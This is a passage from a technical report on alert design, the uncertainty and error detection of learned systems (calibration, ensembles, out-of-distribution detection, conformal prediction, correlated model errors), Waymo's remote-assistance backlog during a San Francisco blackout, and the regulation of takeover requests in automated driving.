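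### Remedies and their costs

Designers can rank alerts so that the most urgent comes first, as cockpits already do with warning, caution and advisory levels. This method is simple because designers set each alert's rank in advance. But the rank reflects how serious the condition would be if the alert were true. A stall is more urgent than a disagreement between instruments, so a ranked list on flight 610 would have put the false stall warning at the top. Ranking also loses its value if designers give too many alerts the highest rank, as at Milford Haven.

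Another option is to suppress alerts when they would do more harm than good. Aircraft commonly hold back minor messages during takeoff because they might distract a pilot into abandoning the takeoff at a dangerous speed. The crew then learns of the fault later. If the fault would have changed the pilots' decision to take off, the designers have made that decision for them. The system also has to identify the phase of flight correctly, and a wrong sensor reading may prevent that.

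Suppressing the alerts that a known fault would cause is riskier, because it can also hide a second real fault. Suppose the software has identified a bad vane and holds back the IAS DISAGREE alert, since a bad vane is known to cause it. A bird strike could damage both the vane and the airspeed probe near it. The crew would get an alert about the vane but none about airspeed, which would suggest that their speeds were good.

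A more careful rule would hold back the alert only while the speed disagreement is about as large as the vane's error can explain. On flight 610 the two displayed speeds differed by 12 or 13 knots at the moments KNKT lists. If engineers had calculated that a 20-degree vane error should produce a gap of about that size, a gap of 60 knots would still trigger the alert. The rule requires a good model of the aircraft, and it could still miss a small second fault.

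Software can go further by grouping alerts by root cause. It looks at the whole pattern and shows one line, such as "left angle of attack failed", with the consequences listed beneath it. This is roughly what the NTSB had in mind. Engineers must first work out which symptoms each fault produces, and the method's accuracy depends on that list. Two faults together may resemble a third. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none because it sends people to the wrong part, as it did at first on Lufthansa flight 1829. Keeping the individual readings available lets people check the diagnosis.

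The alert could instead name the first action. The operator then doesn't have to diagnose anything, which helps greatly when the aircraft is diving. But the right action may depend on the diagnosis the operator has skipped. A real stall calls for lowering the nose, while the false stall warning on the MAX came while a system was already lowering the nose too far. The Ethiopian flight also shows that a correct first action may not be enough. The crew apparently used the right switches, but the aircraft was badly out of trim by then, and they had to hold the nose up by force. An instruction to trim the nose up before using the switches would have been more useful, though longer.

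### Saying only what the listener lacks

Spoken alerts also delay one another. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether an assistant could save time by leaving out what its listener already knew. They recruited 120 people online to monitor four simulated drones, and analysed the 114 whose data passed their quality checks. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, with no colours or flashes to mark dangerous ones. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four values became critical, and participants had to click on them.

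Before each scene, a briefing told participants about either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. One group then heard a conventional assistant, which announced each problem in full and in the order it arose ("drone 3, battery low") until its speaking time ran out, after which it could only beep. The other group heard a planner with about the same speaking time. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner might say only "battery low" and use the saved time to announce something unexpected.

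People with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the conventional assistant. Most of the benefit came in scenes with a thin briefing, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. With a full briefing, the difference was 3.3 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The planner's designers had expected it to help well-informed listeners most. The likely explanation is that the conventional assistant ran out of time. It announced none of the problems that arose late in a scene, and people using it caught 47.3% of those. The planner announced 83.2% of them, and people using it caught 89.5%.

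Participants could usually infer what a shortened alert left out. Their first click after one was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas the words alone would have led them to a correct value 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had found a value the alert referred to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for full alerts. They also found it about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the message, because the shorter wording saved more time than they spent on extra thinking after the alert ended. They rated the planner helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the other assistant, and did not find the task more demanding.

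The experiment doesn't show that shorter wording caused the improvement, because the planner also chose which problems to announce and when. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these effects. The conventional assistant was also a weak comparison, because it handled problems strictly in order of arrival. An assistant that announced unexpected problems first, in full, might have done nearly as well.

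Two other features of the experiment would be hard to reproduce in a cockpit: the planner knew exactly what each participant had been told, and every alert was true. A real system would have to guess what a pilot had noticed and remembered, and if it guessed wrong, it would leave out a word the pilot needed. The Lion Air crew had to decide which alerts to believe, and a clipped message would have given them less information for that decision. Participants with the planner also understood the scene no better afterwards, which would matter if a pilot had to brief someone else or write up the fault for a mechanic.

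### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

A flood of alarms can also come from many machines meeting the same difficulty at once. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis with software that relies heavily on learned models.

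Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explains what happened. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks early on, as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and many requests for confirmation came at once. The remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

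Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and the company suspended its service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, and one car could stop several times, so accounts that reported more than 1,500 stranded cars misread it. Waymo says the total may also include stops caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

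The trouble came on quickly because a backlog builds when requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 25 requests a minute. If cars send 25, each gets a prompt reply. If they send 30, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes. Each waiting car may also block others and cause further requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That can be plenty when cars need help at different times for different reasons, but the power cut left hundreds needing help on the same evening.

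Each request was sensible on its own, as was each alert on flight 610. A car should request help before crossing a junction if its system is uncertain about it. But each car handled the blackout as a local problem, so staff received many separate requests about one event. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car as an independent case.

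The backlog also delayed messages going the other way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, says that 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but cautions that its records were not designed to measure this and that staff were too busy to report everything. At least one blockage, near the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., came well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every blockage.

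Waymo's remedies resemble those for cockpits. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, which groups many symptoms into one event. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they request help less often. This is a form of suppression and carries the same risk. A car set to expect dark signals may be less likely to request help at a junction with another complication, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo has not said how it guards against this.

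Regulators have focused more on emergency access than on the requests themselves. California's new rules for driverless vehicles require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also set standards for remote staff. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved an expansion of the service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff replied that the objection was outside the scope of their review and that road safety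 was a matter for the DMV.

By then Waymo's cars had been caught in another jam, during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked the state for stricter standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

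## Why a learned system often cannot tell that it is wrong

The Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco requested help because their software can recognise a dark traffic light. A learned system can also make a mistake that its software does not detect, and then it fails without requesting help.

An aircraft's computers can check an angle-of-attack vane against another vane or against physics. A classifier, which is a learned system that sorts inputs into categories, usually has no independent reference to check its answers against when it is in use. If it labels a shape at the roadside "shadow", no other part of the program has the right answer. If one did, the developer would probably use that part instead of the classifier. The classifier does produce a confidence score for each answer, and most methods for catching its errors start from that score.

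### Where the confidence score comes from

A classifier computes a raw score for each category in its training data. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into percentages. If z_i is the raw score for category i, the confidence in that category is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose an image gets raw scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "car". The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidences are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

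The percentages always add up to 100, so this classifier cannot express "none of these". It will label a kangaroo in the road as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car. Softmax also uses only the differences between the raw scores. If all three scores dropped by 10, to −5, −8 and −9, the confidence in "pedestrian" would still be 93.6%, even though such low scores might indicate that the image matched none of the classes well.

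Training connects the score to the truth, but only for inputs like those in the training data. The training algorithm penalises the network by −log(p), where p is the confidence it gave to the correct label. Over many similar images, the average penalty is lowest when the confidence matches how often the label is correct. Training does not constrain the score in this way for an input unlike any in the training data. The score measures how well an input fits one learned category compared with the others, so a high score usually means a correct answer on familiar inputs but may not on unfamiliar ones.

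### Calibration, and what an average hides

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort n answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin B_m they compare the share of correct answers, acc(B_m), with the average confidence, conf(B_m), and then take a weighted average of the gaps:

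ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a system gives 600 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 400 at 60% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

A low ECE can hide a serious problem. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, all at 95% confidence. Most of the cases resemble its training data, but 100 do not.

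| | Cases | Stated confidence | Share correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,900 | 95% | 95.5% | about 446 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95% | 45% | 55 |
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 94.995% | about 501 |

The system's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.005 percentage points, which is almost perfect. Yet the system is wrong on more than half of the unfamiliar cases, which make up 1% of all cases but produce 11% of the errors. Alerting the operator whenever confidence falls below 90% would catch none of these errors, while raising the threshold to 96% would flag all 10,000 answers.

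Real systems give a range of scores, and unfamiliar inputs often score lower on average, so a threshold usually catches some of them. But a good calibration figure doesn't guarantee that it will. Measuring calibration separately for unfamiliar inputs would reveal a gap of 50 points, but someone would first have to identify those inputs.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair divides every raw score by a single number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores in the pedestrian example become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the top confidence drops from 93.6% to about 74%. The top category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples held back from training.

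*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident, and it made temperature scaling a popular way to correct this. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, the method cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Two years later, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this and other methods under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* they blurred and distorted test images by increasing amounts. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on ordinary images didn't guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. This would be expected, because developers fit T to examples similar to the training data. In the 10,000-case example, the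 best T is almost exactly 1, so applying it would leave every score almost unchanged.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. Developers typically train the same kind of network several times from different random starting values. The networks learn to give similar answers on inputs like the training data. On other inputs, the training data constrain them less, so their answers may differ, and a large spread is a warning. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles coped with distorted images better than most other methods, and that a handful of networks was often enough.

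Some ships refuel with compressed hydrogen, which is colourless, odourless and easy to ignite. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system built to help control-room operators deal with a leak. In the first ten seconds, seven networks estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A second model then forecasts how the cloud will spread and shows the operator a map with confidence bounds. Across leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second, the networks' combined estimate was off by 0.052 on average, but the error was much larger in a few tests with large leaks.

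Flehmig and colleagues treat disagreement among the seven networks as a rough sign of an unreliable estimate. The sign is only rough because all seven learned from the same few dozen tests and share whatever gaps those tests contain. The disagreement also doesn't reach the forecasting model, which receives the average estimate as a plain number, so its confidence bounds don't widen when the networks disagree. Using this estimate in place of the true leak rate raised the average forecast error by about 40%.

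Ensembles give no warning when every member makes the same mistake. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three language models on medical questions. Without reference documents, all three members gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of questions on average. With documents, the group of the most capable models did so on 9.0%. The models tended to be highly confident when they failed together, so neither disagreement nor a low confidence score would have alerted a doctor.

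### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data, not whether the system's answer is right. In one common design, the network internally summarizes each image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images get similar numbers. The detector measures how far a new image's embedding is from those of familiar images and raises an alert if the distance is too great.

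Developers want such detectors because they can't list the conditions a learned system handles well. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), those conditions are implicit in the model's training data. The paper describes a system for self-steering boats. Ordinary software can keep these boats clear of obstacles, but it doesn't interpret a flag that means divers are in the water, or recognise that a burning boat needs a wider berth. A fast monitor checks for scenes unlike the boat's earlier experience and calls on a slower model only when it finds one. The researchers have tested the monitor at sea on only a few cases.

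Detectors work well when the unfamiliar input is obviously different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of the stronger methods reached an AUC of about 0.96 for plainly different images, such as close-ups of textures, but only about 0.78 for new categories that resembled the familiar ones. The similar images are probably more dangerous, because a person is also most likely to overlook them.

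Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so most of a detector's alerts may be false, as with alarms for rare failures. If a detector flagged 95% of the 100 unfamiliar cases in the earlier example and 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, 16% of its alerts would be correct.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether better algorithms could solve the problem in general. They defined detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the best detector available to it, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no algorithm can do this when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

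An algorithm that learns to detect unfamiliar images trains only on familiar ones. A borderline kind of image might be mostly familiar in one possible future and mostly unfamiliar in another. The training data are the same in both futures, so the algorithm produces the same detector, but the best detector is different in each. That detector must therefore do worse than the best one in at least one of the two futures.

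Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors of limited complexity can't learn to handle every case if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. But Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for instance when the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough. Detectors may still be useful in practice, but engineers have to make assumptions about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and a detector's test results apply only as far as those assumptions hold.

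### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with almost any model and gives a list of answers instead of just one. The list is mathematically guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The developer sets aside 999 labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each one, the error score is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct category. For a target of 95%, the developer takes the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the list for a new input includes every category with a confidence of at least 10%. The clear image in the earlier example gets a list of one, "pedestrian". A blurred image with confidences of 55%, 38% and 7% gets a list of two, which warns the operator not to rely on the top answer.

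If 1 − α is the target probability, the guarantee is

P(the list contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the set-aside cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. If the model is poor, the lists are long, but they still contain the right answer 95% of the time.

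Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose 99% of cases are familiar, and the system's lists contain the right answer for 96% of familiar cases but only 45% of unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is 95.5%, so the guarantee holds, but it is nearly useless to an operator facing an unfamiliar case. If bad weather then raises the unfamiliar share to 20%, coverage drops to about 86%. The operator gets no alert, and the lists may look as short as before.

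Exchangeability can also fail because cases are related. The hydrogen team had 14,694 test readings for its forecasting model, but they came from four experiments, and readings from the same leak resemble one another. The team used a different method for its confidence bounds. If it had used the ranking argument and treated each experiment as one case, it could have guaranteed at most a 4/5, or 80%, probability of covering a fifth experiment. A 95% guarantee would need at least 19 experiments.

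### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low, or defer the case to a person. The threshold rule for alarms applies too. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should refer any case with more than a 5% chance of error. This works only if the estimated chance of error is accurate. For the unfamiliar cases in the table, the stated chance of error was 5% and the true chance was 55%.

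*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested how well a program could avoid wrong answers when some questions were unlike those it was trained on. When the program used its own confidence to decide which questions to skip, it could answer only 48% of the questions while keeping 80% of its answers correct. Using a separate model to predict the program's errors raised this to 56%. That model had learned from some unfamiliar questions, though of a different type from those in the test.

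A learned system can easily abstain when doing nothing is safe. A program that sorts X-rays can leave one for a radiologist, but a moving boat has to do something while it waits for a person. Christensen and colleagues gave their slower model a small set of paths that stay on the water, and it picks one or holds the boat in place. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices agreed with people's judgments better than simple rules based only on geometry, and they kept the boat further from fires.

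Referrals also depend on having enough people to handle them, as Waymo found in the power cut. The person may do no better than the system, because someone who receives only the hardest cases, without the context that ordinary ones provide, can't be expected to match their usual accuracy.

### Why copies do not give redundancy

A developer might hope to catch errors by running two models and alerting the operator when they disagree. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. Then

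P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both err in 0.01% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both err in about 0.5% of cases, which is 50 times as often. Disagreement between the models still exposes about half of the first one's errors, but an engineer who had assumed independence would have expected it to expose 99%.

Two identical copies of a model that always gives the same output for the same input have a correlation of 1, so the second adds nothing. Language models usually include some randomness, so their copies can differ slightly. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of a language model interpret a teammate's behaviour in a cooperative card game. Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, depending on the version,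 and three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were all wrong 3.5 times as often. A mixed group of four Claude models misread a teammate together in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of the strongest one, even though the mixed group's members were less accurate individually. Mixing models reduced the effect of each model's quirks, but the models still shared a difficulty with the task.

The same pattern appears in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models.

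Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or a basic design, and when they are more accurate. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. More accurate models make fewer errors, but comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

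In medicine, a second AI system may be a poor check on the first because both can fail on the same cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult cases based on real patients. All seven failed on 11 of them, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with an expected 66.8% if their failures had been independent. The difference is modest, and hard cases chosen to expose failures will produce more joint failures than a hospital's normal work would.

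Voting among models can't remove errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

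*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the limit mathematically. With enough votes, the majority is wrong on every question where each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose any one answer has an 80% chance of being wrong on the hardest 5% of questions and a 2% chance on the rest. A single answer is then wrong 5.9% of the time. Taking the majority of three reduces this to 4.6%, but with many more votes the error rate rises towards 5%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hard questions. The calculation assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. If wrong answers are spread across many options, the most common answer can still be right.

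A mistake in the answer key can make several correct models look wrong on the same question, which inflates the measured correlation between their errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on 41 questions and found an average correlation of 0.43 between which questions each got right. After a provisional regrading, the correlation fell to 0.21. Both figures are imprecise because the sample is small. But even at 0.21, two models that each err 1% of the time would both err in about 0.22% of cases, 22 times as often as if their errors were independent.

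Developers can look for models that make different mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their replies to 100 open-ended prompts. Compressing two texts together saves more space than compressing them separately if they share patterns, so the researchers could measure how much structure the models' replies shared, after allowing for how often each character appeared. They then checked which models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

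The least similar pairs of models by this measure shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Comparing the meaning of the replies did not help, since shared failure was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. The method could help a developer choose a second model, but it predicts shared errors only weakly, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

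### Checks from outside the model

Learned systems often have independent references, though less complete ones than a second vane. The closest equivalent is a different type of sensor. A camera-based classifier may miss a pedestrian in the dark, and a second camera with the same software would probably miss the pedestrian too. Radar doesn't depend on light, so it can still detect an object. The radar may not distinguish a person from a signpost, but an unexplained echo is enough reason to slow down.

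Checks based on physical limits catch other errors. A tracked "pedestrian" moving at 100 kilometres per hour is a mistake, whatever its confidence score. In the hydrogen system, rules written by a human expert reject missing readings and sensors stuck on one value before they reach the learned models. The emergency shutdown uses no AI and closes the valves when a sensor measures enough hydrogen to burn, even if the forecast shows no danger. This seems wise because it limits the harm from a confident but wrong forecast.

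Later outcomes can also expose errors. They usually come too late to help with the case itself, but they show whether a model is getting worse and let developers correct its confidence scores. This works well in weather forecasting, where every forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024), a learned weather model, produces sets of forecasts whose spread roughly matches the size of their errors. Outcomes are less reliable feedback when people act on the prediction. For example, a patient who gets early treatment may never develop the predicted illness.

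The hydrogen forecasts also did well when the team compared them with measurements. The ranges that should have contained 95% of readings contained 99.0%, and those that should have contained 50% contained 88.3%. By the strict definition they were not well calibrated, but they were too cautious rather than overconfident. However, the 95% ranges were on average about 13 percentage points wide, and hydrogen can burn at a concentration of 4%, so many forecasts would leave the operator unsure whether the gas would reach that level. A version with different statistical assumptions had narrower ranges but often missed the true value for leaks above 0.8 grams per second, where it had few training examples.

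These results come from a test channel 5.8 metres long, and Flehmig and colleagues expect to retrain the system for a real ship. The results still suggest that learned systems can give useful confidence figures when the task is narrow, the quantity is measurable and the developers check the figures against new data.

### What EASA's guidance asks for

The European regulator's current guidance on learned systems in aviation asks for several of these safeguards together. EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as part of a team, and it isn't binding. A company seeking approval should design the system to:

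- give an indication of confidence in its output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty;
- monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, in both range and distribution;
- monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
- monitor whether its confidence stays at the specified level.

The system should record the results of this monitoring so that people can later check whether its inputs have drifted from what the designers assumed.

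The separate check on inputs matters most for the 10,000-case example. A monitor that checked only confidence would pass all 100 unfamiliar cases, while one that checked the inputs might catch some of them. Checking the distribution of inputs as well as their range also helps, because each measurement can be normal even when the combination is unusual. But Fang and colleagues proved that detectors have limits, which the guidance can't remove, so a company would still need to explain which unfamiliar conditions its monitor can detect.

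EASA also says that training and instructions should include procedures for responding to the monitors. If the system is operating in unsafe conditions, the user should learn of it in time to take corrective action. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) added that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

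The rules are still developing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA's announcement, the new issue extends to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be somewhere else or not present. A warning about unsafe conditions would then have to reach someone who may not be watching, or the system would need a safe action it could take alone.

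## Handing control back to a person in time

Some automated cars alert the person in the driving seat and, if nobody responds, stop by themselves. Engineers call the alert a takeover request and the automatic stop a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The warning a driver needs depends on what the car allows them to do. SAE International, an engineering body, divides driving automation into levels. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. The driver can look away from the road but must respond to a takeover request.

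### The time budget

The time budget for a takeover runs from when the system detects its limit to when the car reaches it. In that time the system must warn the driver, who must look up, understand the situation, decide what to do and steer or brake. The car then needs time to slow down or settle into its new path.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its system detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead that it can't handle. The car would get there in 7.2 seconds. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 55 metres, so the driver has to start braking within the first 145 metres, or 5.2 seconds. If the software spends one second confirming the obstacle, the driver has 4.2 seconds left. At 130 km/h, the driver would have only about 2 seconds left.

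Limits that the system can predict are much easier to handle. If the map shows that the motorway ends in two kilometres, the car can issue a takeover request early and repeat it.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns this sequence into law for automated lane keeping systems. These are level 3 systems for roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. The "01 series" of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets these timings:

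| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, add a sound or vibration, and switch off any entertainment on the built-in displays |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and include a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and stop in the safest place it can reach, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s² |

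The car keeps driving throughout the transition demand. After a severe failure, such as the loss of a main control unit, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once.

The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over, but it may reach a hazard sooner. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The regulation requires the car's sensors to reach only 150 metres ahead at that speed, which it covers in about 4 seconds. The car therefore can't rely on the driver to avoid a newly detected obstacle, and the regulation requires it to make an emergency manoeuvre itself if a collision is imminent. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524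 metres before the exit.

The car must also keep checking that the driver is able to respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. Together, these limits mean that almost a minute could pass between a driver falling asleep and the car starting to stop, which is tolerable only because the system is still driving.

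### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two texts, draft Regulation 185, is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027, six months after the UN's notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

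*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules separate systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that needs one must verify that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which replaces the older idea of a minimal risk manoeuvre.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the new rules depend more on each manufacturer's safety case and on in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. This seems reasonable for takeover requests, because the time needed for a safe takeover depends on the car's speed and on what the driver is doing. But it also makes a lot depend on how hard regulators question a manufacturer's evidence. Some details are unsettled. An April 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs'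 *ADS* (2026), removed an explanatory passage because the drafting group had not fully explored how fallback should differ between the two kinds of system.

### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes. They were faster in urgent situations, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

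The last of these findings suggests that drivers in experiments with several takeovers respond faster than they would on the road, where a request might come after months without one. The average takeover time is also a poor basis for design, since many drivers are slower. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, so the gap between the slowest drivers and the average is widest in situations that are already hard.

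Drivers take longer to resume control when they aren't in a hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people resume control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. Their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 for those who had been reading. Some of them would not yet have taken control when a car under Regulation 157 began to stop.

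In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds reacted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. Weaver and DeLucia later combined 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022) and found only weak evidence that having less time impairs performance. They found clearer evidence that doing other tasks impairs it, especially tasks that compete with driving for the same senses or attention.

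Most of these studies measure the time until the driver first steers or brakes, which is well before the driver has full control. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, measured how steadily people steered in a simulator after automation handed back control. Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel within 3 seconds and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later.

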